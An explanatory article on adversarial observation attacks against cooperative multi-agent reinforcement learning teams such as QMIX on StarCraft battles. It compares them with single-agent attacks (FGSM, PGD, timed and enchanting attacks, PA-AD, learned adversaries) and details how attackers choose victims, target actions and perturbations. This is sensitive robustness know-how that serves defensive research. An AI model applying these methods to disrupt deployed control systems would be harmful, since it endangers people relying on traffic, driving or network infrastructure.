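# Why attacking cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is harder than attacking single agents: team reward estimation, non-differentiable models and low-dimensional observations

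## Cooperating teams, adversarial perturbations and the three obstacles

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (c-MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. An agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and picks an action. Researchers have tried the approach on traffic lights, autonomous driving and mobile-phone base stations, where many controllers serve one goal but each has only part of the information.

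The agents are usually neural networks, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can completely alter its output. Somebody who tampers with what one team member observes may therefore be able to ruin the result for everyone. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) carried out what they believed to be the first study of such attacks on cooperating teams. They argued that the attacks known from single agents do not carry over directly, for three reasons.

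### A small battle as the example

A standard test for such teams is SMAC, a set of 14 small battles that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) built from the computer game StarCraft II in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. SMAC keeps the game's combat but leaves out gathering resources and building bases. Each unit on the learning side has its own agent, and the game's built-in scripted opponent commands the other side. In the battle called 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters.

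At each time step an agent receives a list of numbers giving the distance, relative x and y position, health, shield and unit type of every other living unit within a sight range of nine. The list also includes the agent's own condition and its possible movements. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count 80 numbers for 2s3z. An agent's network often also takes in the agent's last action (11 entries) and a tag that identifies the agent (5 entries), which would explain why Lin and colleagues report 96 features on the same map. SMAC divides the features by their maximum values, so a Stalker at half health appears as 0.5. An agent can't tell from the list whether a missing teammate is out of sight or dead.

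The agent then picks one of 11 actions: move north, south, east or west, stop, attack one of the five enemies, or do nothing, which only dead units may do. It can attack only within a range of six, so it often sees an enemy it cannot yet hit.

All five agents receive the same reward, which doesn't show how much each one contributed. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) give the team points for the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for killing all opponents, then scale the total so that the maximum is 20. With the hit points and shields they list (80 and 80 for a Stalker, 100 and 50 for a Zealot), damage accounts for 770 of the 1,020 unscaled points available in this battle. A team can therefore lose every game and still collect a good part of the maximum reward, so the reward and the win rate are worth reading separately.

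Winning this battle takes some coordination. Rashid and colleagues found that a trained team's Zealots first blocked the enemy Zealots while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance. If one Stalker wanders off, the team loses a good part of its firepower.

*MA-JEPA* (2026) still uses this battle and classes it as easy, and Samvelyan and colleagues report that the best method they tested won more than 95% of games in every easy battle. This is convenient for studying attacks, because an undisturbed team hardly ever loses, so losses under attack must come from the attack. It is also a narrow test, because the make-up of the teams and their starting positions stay fixed on each SMAC map, as Lee and colleagues note. In the successor benchmark, *SMACv2* (2022), both change from episode to episode.

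### From a shared reward to single actions

The usual formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$G = \langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle .$$

In the battle, a state $s \in S$ is the full situation on the map, and there are $n = 5$ agents. Each agent $i$ picks an action $u^i$ from the set $U$, and the five choices form the joint action $\mathbf{u}$. The function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and $r(s, \mathbf{u})$ gives the shared reward. Each agent receives only an observation $z^i \in Z$, which the function $O$ derives from the state, and must choose its action based on its history $\tau^i$ of observations and past actions.

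The quantity that the team tries to raise, and an attacker tries to lower, is the team return:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, the usual value in SMAC experiments, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

A Q-value is an estimate of the return that follows from taking a given action now. For a whole team it is $Q(s, \mathbf{u}) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, \mathbf{u}_t = \mathbf{u}]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. A lone agent with good Q-values needs only to act greedily, which means picking the action with the highest Q-value, the argmax. Suppose a Stalker's Q-values are 6.1 for attacking the nearest Zealot, 5.9 for stepping back and 3.0 for walking away to the north, so it attacks. An attacker who can shift the first two values relative to each other by a little over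 0.2 can make the Stalker step back, but sending it north takes a shift of more than 3.

Choosing actions greedily is difficult for a team. Five agents with 11 actions each have $11^5 = 161{,}051$ joint actions, and the best one depends on a state that none of them observes. The common solution is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm has access to the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

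This only works if the separate choices add up to a good joint choice. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, secured that with a plain sum. In their method, VDN, the joint action-value is

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = Q_1(\tau^1, u^1) + Q_2(\tau^2, u^2) + \dots + Q_n(\tau^n, u^n) ,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ collects the histories of all the agents. When each agent maximises its own term, the sum is at its maximum too, so five independent choices give the same joint action that a central planner would pick.

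QMIX, the method behind most of the attacks on SMAC teams discussed here, loosens the sum to a weaker condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i .$$

In words, $Q_{tot}$ must never fall when one agent's Q-value rises. This condition ensures that $Q_{tot}$ is at its maximum when each agent takes the action with its own highest Q-value, because switching the agents to those actions one by one, from any joint action, never lowers $Q_{tot}$. A mixing network combines the individual Q-values, and its non-negative weights guarantee the condition. Other networks compute those weights from the full state.

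The extra freedom helps even in tiny games. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, two agents each choose A or B and jointly earn 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of one term per agent fits these payoffs. VDN learned values of about 6.5, 2.3 and −1.9, while QMIX matched the true payoffs to two decimals.

The mixing network is not used after training, so developers can drop it, and an attacker who breaks into a deployed agent may find no estimate of the team return. The individual Q-values cannot replace that estimate because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, each $Q_i$ is strictly speaking only a utility function, which ranks one agent's actions and does not by itself estimate an expected return.

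### Small changes to the input

Research on input attacks began with images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small, intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. In the paper's best-known example, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to each colour value no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

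The same idea applies to an agent. The attacker replaces the observation $o$ of one team member, the victim agent, by $\tilde{o} = o + \eta$ and keeps the observation perturbation $\eta$ within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

$$\|\eta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\eta\|_p = \Big( \sum_j |\eta_j|^p \Big)^{1/p} .$$

The choice of $p$ determines which perturbations count as small. If a perturbation raises one entry of the list by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4, its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) is 0.7, its L2 norm (the Euclidean length) is 0.5, and its L-infinity norm (the largest absolute change) is 0.4. Some attacks instead limit L0, the number of entries that change, which is 2 here. A small budget in one norm can allow a large change in another. For example, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows all 96 entries to change by 0.1 at once, which gives an L1 norm of 9.6.

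For images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat such norms as rough measures of what a human viewer would notice. This interpretation does not suit SMAC well, because nobody looks at the numbers. A change of 0.1 in a Stalker's health entry means eight hit points, which might pass as a measurement error. The same change in a unit-type entry has no meaning in the game, and a simple check could catch it.

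An untargeted attack tries to cause any output other than the correct one, while a targeted attack tries to cause one particular output. Agents have no correct label, so the attacker normally uses the action $y$ that the agent would take without the attack. A targeted attack also needs a target action $t$, the harmful action that the attacker wants the victim agent to choose. Targeted attacks suit teams better because many wrong actions do little harm. Lin and colleagues chose a two-step attack that first selects a target action and then searches for a perturbation that induces it.

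The simplest way to find a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the two versions side by side, here with an observation as the input:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(\theta, o, y)\big) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$\tilde{o} = o - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(\theta, o, t)\big) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

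$L$ is a loss, a number that is low when the network with weights $\theta$ favours the given action. Its gradient shows, for each entry of the observation, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every entry with a nonzero gradient by $\epsilon$, the most the L-infinity budget allows, away from $y$ in the first version and towards $t$ in the second. This takes one backward pass through the network.

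One large step relies on a gradient that may hold only close to the starting point. The iterated version takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$o_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{o,\epsilon}\Big( o_k - \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(\theta, o_k, t)\big) \Big), \qquad o_0 = o .$$

The clipping operation pulls every entry back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For an untargeted attack, the minus sign becomes a plus and $y$ replaces $t$. The general name for this scheme is projected gradient descent (PGD). With another norm, the attacker projects back onto the allowed region for that norm, and many implementations start from a random point inside it. Carlini and Wagner report that iteration gave better results than the single step.

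Both methods need the gradient, and so in principle the victims' network weights. An attacker who can read those weights has white-box access, while one who can't has black-box access. A black-box attacker can still train a surrogate model on the victim's outputs, attack the surrogate, and apply the resulting perturbation to the victim. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider it optimistic to assume that an attacker can even train a surrogate, and study attackers who have only the agents' observations or no access at all.

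### Why test for the worst case

Lin and colleagues consider it necessary to understand these weaknesses before using c-MARL in critical infrastructure. Ordinary testing does not provide that understanding, because random noise seldom lines up with the direction in which a network is sensitive. Training on random noise also helps little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on randomly perturbed digits, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a similar network trained on FGSM examples. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists flawed and inaccurate sensors alongside malicious tampering as sources of wrong observations, and a worst-case test also covers any sensor fault that stays within the test's perturbation budget.

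But a test of this kind is only as good as the attack. Carlini and Wagner explain that a successful attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, but a weak attack that often fails shows very little. Whether teams are harder to attack matters in practice because an evaluator could mistake a poor attack for a robust team if existing methods fail because they are poorly suited to teams.

### The three obstacles

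Lin and colleagues give two different lists of reasons why cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is harder to attack than a single agent. According to the abstract, the team reward and the effect of one agent's misprediction on it are hard to estimate, the models are non-differentiable, and the feature space is low-dimensional.

The introduction combines the first two obstacles into one. The network that estimates $Q_{tot}$ is trained on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, so it predicts poorly once an agent misbehaves. The estimate also involves non-differentiable operations, such as taking a maximum. The introduction then adds a new obstacle, labelled "Misclassification ≠ Reward". An attacker may induce many wrong actions and still fail, because a wrong action matters only if it lowers the long-term reward. The last obstacle is still low dimensionality, because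 short feature vectors limit how an adversary can perturb them.

The four claims vary in scope. The abstract's remark about non-differentiable models is broader than the introduction supports, since the introduction places the problem in estimating the team reward. The victim agent's network is an ordinary neural network, and the second step of the attack uses its gradients. The point about harmless mistakes also applies to a single agent, which can recover from a wrong action.

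Whether the inputs in SMAC count as low-dimensional depends on the comparison. Samvelyan and colleagues, whose comparisons included simple grid worlds, call them high-dimensional. Lin and colleagues compare them with images, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the input here has 96.

The four claims concern how hard it is to find a harmful perturbation, not how much damage it does once found, so they do not imply that a team is safer. Lin and colleagues hypothesised that the cooperation that lets a team outperform separate agents also makes it more vulnerable when one member fails.

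## How single agents are attacked, and which difficulties they already pose

The first attacks on trained agents date from 2017 and targeted agents that act alone. The first study of attacks on teams came three years later. The claim that teams are harder to attack rests on a comparison with these single-agent attacks.

### Gradient attacks on Atari players

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents that played four Atari video games from the screen. Each agent's policy, its rule for turning an observation into an action, was a neural network. The network's input was the last four frames, each scaled down to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers.

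They applied untargeted FGSM at every time step, pushing the input away from the action that the policy rated highest. This is straightforward when the policy outputs a probability for each action. A deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs Q-values, simply takes the argmax. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters which action comes out on top, so the gradient is zero for nearly every input. Huang and colleagues got round this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

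$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/T}}, \qquad T = 1 .$$

These probabilities change smoothly with the input. The softmax served only to compute the perturbation, and the agent went on choosing by argmax.

Perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, on pixel values from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. A change that small disappears when the image is stored with the usual 8 bits per pixel. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, so the argmax did not protect them. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also worked, though less well, especially when a different algorithm had produced that policy.

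### Choosing the moment

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues (2017) objected that perturbing every frame ignores how successive frames are related and makes the attack easier to notice. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and miss. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward.

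An episode of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ choices of when to strike, too many to search. Lin, Hong and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb, which is to attack when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. For a DQN they measured the preference as

$$c(s) = \max_a p(a \mid s) - \min_a p(a \mid s)$$

and attacked whenever $c(s)$ reached a threshold. Take the Stalker from the first section, with Q-values of 6.1, 5.9 and 3.0. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.44 and 0.02, so $c$ is about 0.51. The perturbation then aims at the action with the lowest probability. Across five Atari games, this did as much damage as an attack on every frame while disturbing only 25% of the steps on average. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, also found in Pong that an attacker can save perturbations, using the agent's value function (its estimate of the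 return from the present state) to decide when to strike.

A second method from Lin, Hong and colleagues, the enchanting attack, steers the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing:

1. A video-prediction network forecasts the screen that would follow a given series of actions.
2. A planner samples 2,000 such series, keeps the 400 whose forecasts end closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats.
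3. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best plan, then observes the result and plans afresh.

In three of the five games, the attack steered the agent to the attacker's chosen target in more than 70% of trials when the target was less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several randomly appearing enemies made the forecasts less accurate. An attacker who plans ahead against a team would also have to forecast what the agent's teammates and opponents will do.

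### The best perturbation as a learning problem

These methods rely on rules of thumb, which leaves open how bad things could get. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the question an exact form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the standard model of a single agent's task: a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The agent acts on the false state $\hat{s}$, while the world moves on from the true one. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the expected return under the strongest attack satisfies

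$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \big[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s') \big] ,$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state and $R$ the reward. Starting from any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and applying the right-hand side over and over leads to the solution, so a computer can find the worst case for a small problem. The term $\tilde{V}(s')$ matters here. It means that the attacker takes its own later perturbations into account, whereas a DQN's Q-value assumes that the agent will play its best from the next step on.

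Solving the equation directly requires the transition probabilities, which an attacker rarely knows. An attacker can instead use the critic, a value network left over from training, to find harmful perturbations. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 inputs, but the reward fell only from 4,619 to 4,589, a smaller drop than random noise caused. This was partly because the robot's critic rates states and not actions, so the attacker could only look for false states with a low value, which do not necessarily trigger bad actions. The researchers then trained a new Q-network on recordings of the robot's behaviour, with a penalty that kept its estimates steady under small changes to the action. In this attack, which they call Robust Sarsa, perturbations under the same budget reduced the reward to 914.

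In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. If the agent's policy stays fixed, the agent and its surroundings form one environment for the attacker. At each step, the attacker sees the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the budget. The agent reacts, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker must be able to run the agent many times, but it needs no gradients from the agent and no access to its weights. Under this attack, some simulated robots moved in the opposite direction to their goal.

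The same paper gives an example without a neural network. An agent in a small grid world follows a policy that is optimal as long as it sees its true position, but an attacker who can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell can repeatedly lead it into a trap. A more robust network would not fix this weakness, because the policy itself does not account for false observations.

### Separating the harmful action from the perturbation

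An attacker trained this way must output one number for every input, which is manageable for a robot with 17 inputs but very difficult for a screen full of pixels. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the job between two components in an attack called PA-AD. The "director", trained by reinforcement learning, selects the direction in which to push the agent's behaviour. The "actor" uses the gradients of the agent's network to find a perturbation that does so. If the agent always takes its top-rated action, the director simply picks a target action $t$, and the actor looks for

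$$\arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big( \pi(t \mid \hat{s}) - \max_{a \neq t} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big) ,$$

the false state in which $t$ leads the other actions by the widest margin. The two-step attack on teams had used a similar division a year earlier.

The director's task is small because an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director, combined with an actor that solves its own part exactly, yields the strongest attack the budget permits. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The attacker that learns perturbations directly left the score at 20 after the same number of training steps. However, PA-AD requires white-box access.

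The two methods' results are closer on simulated robots. The table gives the average rewards that Sun and colleagues report. The budget is the largest change allowed to any one input.

| Robot | Inputs | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
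| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD has its largest lead on Ant, which has the most inputs. On HalfCheetah, the directly learned adversary did more damage than PA-AD, although PA-AD is optimal in theory. The proof applies to an ideal director, which training may not find.

### Single-agent attacks in 2026

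Recent attacks also use what the attacker did earlier in the episode. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer to generate each perturbation from the history of states, actions and perturbations, and compares it with eight other attacks on the game Breakout. A DQN agent that scored 356 without an attack scored 34 under FGSM, 58 under the timed attack, 46 under PA-AD and 7 under the transformer. When the attackers had to use a substitute policy, the scores were 118, 68, 98 and 28, in the same order.

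FGSM beat PA-AD in the white-box test. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on their own Breakout agent, which scored 44 points under PA-AD and 86 under the attack of Huang and colleagues. The two studies use different agents and limit perturbations by different norms. Rankings of attacks can evidently change with the set-up even for a single agent playing the same game, so rankings on teams call for caution.

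Other work tests agents with low-dimensional observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a lunar-landing task with 8 inputs and a driving task with 25. Some common defences harmed the agents more than the attacks did, and the researchers conclude that no universally effective defence exists yet.

Attackers also need less access than before. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of safe behaviour, which need not come from the robot under attack. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on the learned simulators that some agents use to plan and train. One of these attacks perturbs an image so that the simulator represents it as a different state,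 and the agent then plans from the wrong state.

### The three obstacles in the single-agent case

Single agents can also make mistakes that do little harm, whether for one move, as in the Pong example, or for a whole episode, as in Walker2d. When Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed the Walker2d robot's actions as much as the budget allowed, its reward fell only from 4,619 to 4,469. Pushing an agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value is also unreliable. In the Pong test by Sun and colleagues, this lowered the DQN agent's reward from 21 to 14, while pushing the agent off its preferred action lowered it to −10. The budget may have been too small to make the agent choose the lowest-rated action, or the Q-values may have been inaccurate.

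Theory offers little help in predicting the damage. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the largest loss of expected return is at most

$$\alpha \, \max_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R| .$$

$D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the action probabilities move on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent that acts by argmax, it equals 1 as soon as the attacker can change the action in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then 19,802 times the largest reward. Any two returns differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

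Attackers of single agents also struggle to estimate how much reward a mistake will lose. A DQN's Q-values assume good play, the same assumption that Lin and colleagues criticise in a team's value network, and the critic left over from training the Walker2d agent was useless to the attacker. The remedies, training a new value network or using an attacker that learns directly from the reward, came from work on single agents or appeared there independently.

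Missing gradients are also a problem when attacking a single agent. A DQN agent chooses its action with an argmax, which has no useful gradient, and neither an Atari game nor an ordinary robot simulator provides a gradient of the reward. The attacker can replace the argmax with the softmax and work around the missing reward gradient by trial and error, which takes many practice episodes.

Observation length differs more between Atari and SMAC than between single agents and teams. The Stalker in SMAC has 96 inputs, which is between the 17 of the Walker2d robot and the 111 of the Ant robot, and attacks on both robots succeed. Those attacks use much larger budgets, 0.05 to 0.15 per input compared with 0.0002 to 0.005 per pixel in the Atari tests by Sun and colleagues. The larger budgets are consistent with short observations leaving an attacker less room, but the inputs have different scales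 and the tasks differ, so the ratio of budgets does not measure the effect of observation length. The contrast between the robots and Pong suggests that short observations even help an attacker that learns perturbations directly.

### What only teams have

Teammates whose policies stay fixed are part of the environment from the victim agent's point of view. Lin and colleagues (2020) used this to turn the search for harmful actions into a single-agent learning problem, with the same mathematics as for a lone agent but an unusual environment.

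The attacker now learns from a shared reward to which four agents that aren't under attack also contribute. If the victim Stalker walks away and the others happen to fight well, the reward may hardly change, and the attacker may need many battles to learn that walking away hurts the team. A single agent's reward also depends on chance, but not on what teammates do.

Teammates also react to the victim's behaviour. In 2s3z, the other four agents see the battle correctly and pursue the same goal as the victim, whereas a Pong paddle has no teammates to help when it moves the wrong way. These agents may compensate by finishing off the victim's target, which weakens the attack, or the victim's odd behaviour may draw them out of position, which strengthens it. The formal model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

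An attacker facing a team must also choose a victim, which Lin and colleagues fixed in advance. If the attacker may instead disturb one of five agents or none at each step, the $2^L$ possible schedules for a single agent become $6^L$. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker learn to make this choice during the battle. One classifier picks the victim and a second picks its harmful action, because learning both at once made the search too large. Being able to switch victims makes the best attack harder to find but never weaker, since the attacker can always stay with one victim.

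Finally, QMIX computes a team's value by combining the agents' Q-values in a mixing network. A lone DQN's Q-values estimate its own return, so a gap of 3 between two actions estimates how much return it loses by choosing the worse one. In QMIX, the loss also depends on the weight that the mixing network gives to that agent in the current state. Suppose training had doubled all of the Stalker's Q-values and halved the mixing network's weights on them. $Q_{tot}$ and every decision would be the same as before, but $c$ in the timing rule would rise from 0.51 to 0.60, which could put it above the attacker's threshold. An attacker choosing which agent to disturb, and when, therefore cannot simply compare the agents' Q-values and needs some estimate of the team return.

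## Theory of team reward: what one agent's mistake costs

Suppose an attacker can make one Stalker take any action for one step. To pick the most harmful action, the attacker needs to know how far each one would reduce the team return below what the best joint action brings. $Q_{tot}$ estimates the team return for every combination of actions, but it can misjudge these reductions for two reasons. First, QMIX can represent only some functions, so $Q_{tot}$ may not match the true returns even after unlimited training. Second, the training method values each action as if the whole team played perfectly from the next step on, which a team under continued attack does not do.

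### The cost of a restricted form

Under QMIX's monotonic condition, $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one agent's Q-value rises. Each agent's actions therefore keep the same ranking (apart from ties) whatever its teammates do. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) calls a value function nonmonotonic if an agent's ranking changes with its teammates' actions. Such functions arise easily when agents have to match each other's actions, because going left, for example, is then best only if the others go left too.

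Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, worked out what QMIX does with a function of this kind. They studied an idealised version that stores values in a table and tries every joint action. At each round it computes a target value for every joint action and then replaces the targets with the closest function that QMIX can represent. This replacement is a projection:

$$\Pi_{Qmix} Q = \underset{q \in \mathcal{Q}^{mix}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{\mathbf{u}} \big( Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - q(s,\mathbf{u}) \big)^2 .$$

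$\mathcal{Q}^{mix}$ is the set of all monotonic functions of the agents' Q-values. The sum weights all joint actions equally, including those the team would never choose.

Two agents each choose A or B once. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If A ranks above B for both agents, a monotonic function must assign the mixed pairs values at least as high as that of (B, B). The true values, 0 and 6, violate this order, so the closest fit assigns all three pairs the average of their true values, 2. The pair (A, A) keeps its value of 10. The squared error is $2^2 + 2^2 + 4^2 = 24$. The other possible rankings give errors of about 51 and 67, so this fit is the best.

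One mistake actually lowers the team's payoff by 10, while two mistakes lower it by only 4. The fit puts the loss at 8 in both cases, so an attacker relying on it would slightly underestimate the damage from attacking one agent and greatly overestimate the damage from attacking both. The second mistake raises the payoff from 0 to 6, which no monotonic function with this ranking can represent.

The idealised version weights all joint actions equally. Rashid and colleagues point out that the real algorithm learns from stored experience, so it weights each joint action by how often the team took it. Suppose both agents have learned to choose A but still act at random 5% of the time. The pair (A, A) then makes up 95.1% of the data, each mixed pair 2.4% and (B, B) only 0.06%. The table shows how this changes the fit. It also includes VDN, which can only add up one term per agent.

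| | Both A | One A, one B | Both B | Cost of one mistake | Cost of two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| QMIX, equal weights | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| QMIX, 5% random actions | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| VDN, equal weights | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| VDN, 5% random actions | 10.0 | 0.4 | −9.2 | 9.6 | 19.2 |

With realistic data, both methods estimate nearly correctly how much one mistake lowers the team's reward, but their estimates for two mistakes are badly wrong. This pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. If the team's usual joint action is the best one, even a plain sum of per-agent terms can match its value and the value of every joint action that contains a single mistake, because each agent's term only has to account for that agent's own mistakes. The restricted form should therefore be a bigger problem for an attacker who disturbs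 several agents than for one who disturbs a single Stalker. However, this argument covers one fully observed state, whereas in a battle each Q-value depends only on what one agent has seen, and one mixing network has to serve many states.

The error is more serious when QMIX settles on the wrong joint action. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, two agents each have three actions. The team earns 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The equal-weight fit gives −12 to the best joint action and 0 to the four pairs that avoid the first action. An attacker who trusted these values and could steer both agents would raise the team's payoff from 0 to 8.

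### Good play from the next step on

Giving $Q_{tot}$ a more flexible form would not remove the other source of error, which lies in what QMIX trains $Q_{tot}$ to predict. The target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{u}') ,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum stands for the best joint action available there. A perfect $Q_{tot}$ would thus give the return after making a mistake once and then playing flawlessly.

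In a simple example, two agents have ten steps to press a lever together. The first time both press in the same step, the team earns 10 points and the task ends. There is no discounting. If one agent fails to press at step 1, the pair can still press at step 2 and earn 10, so the team loses nothing. The same is true for each step up to step 9. Only a miss at step 10 reduces the reward, and the team then loses all 10 points. But an attacker who makes one agent miss at every step also takes all 10 points from the team, even though none of the first nine misses reduces the reward by itself.

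Perfect values add up correctly here, since nine losses of 0 and one of 10 give the right total. But the attacker has to start at step 1, when the values give no reason to prefer one action to another. An undisturbed team never reaches the only step where a miss loses points, so an attacker who waits for that step never attacks. Discounting hardly changes this, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a miss at step 1 loses 0.1 points.

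An attack that only partly succeeds can also reduce the team's reward very little. If each attempt to cause a miss succeeds with 90% probability, independently of the others, the team misses all ten chances 35% of the time and loses 3.5 points on average. At 50%, the average loss is 0.01 points. The number of wrong actions an attack causes can therefore be a poor guide to the reward it destroys, a point Lin and colleagues made under the label "Misclassification ≠ Reward".

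StarCraft battles are less extreme, but a team can also recover from a single mistake in them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one agent's action at one step has little effect on the return in SMAC. Most of the reward comes from damage, which the team deals gradually over many steps. A Stalker that misses one chance to shoot can often make up for it. The differences in $Q_{tot}$ between actions are therefore small, and even modest errors in an attacker's estimates can change which action looks worst.

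The attacker needs to estimate the value of an action when the attack continues. For single agents, the state-adversarial equation defines this value by taking a minimum over future perturbations. For a team, the attacker can approximate it by training an adversary with reinforcement learning. The attacker can also re-estimate the team's value with Sarsa, which learns from the actions the team actually takes next and so at least avoids assuming perfect play. In either case, the estimate has to reflect how the other agents respond, since they may keep cooperating and resist the attack.

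### Mistakes that training rarely shows

QMIX learns about bad joint actions mainly through exploration. Each agent normally takes the action with its highest Q-value, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. If $m$ of the $n$ agents take their preferred action and every agent has $|U|$ actions available, the probability of a given joint action is

$$\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}\Big)^{n-m} \Big(1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}\Big)^{m} .$$

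In the SMAC experiments of Tao and colleagues, the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. At the final rate, five living agents with ten available actions each all take their preferred action in 79% of steps. A particular agent makes a particular mistake while the others take their preferred actions in 0.42% of steps, which is enough to learn from. Particular mistakes by two particular agents occur together in about 0.002% of steps. The chance that exploration makes one agent repeat the same mistake ten times in a row is about $10^{-23}$.

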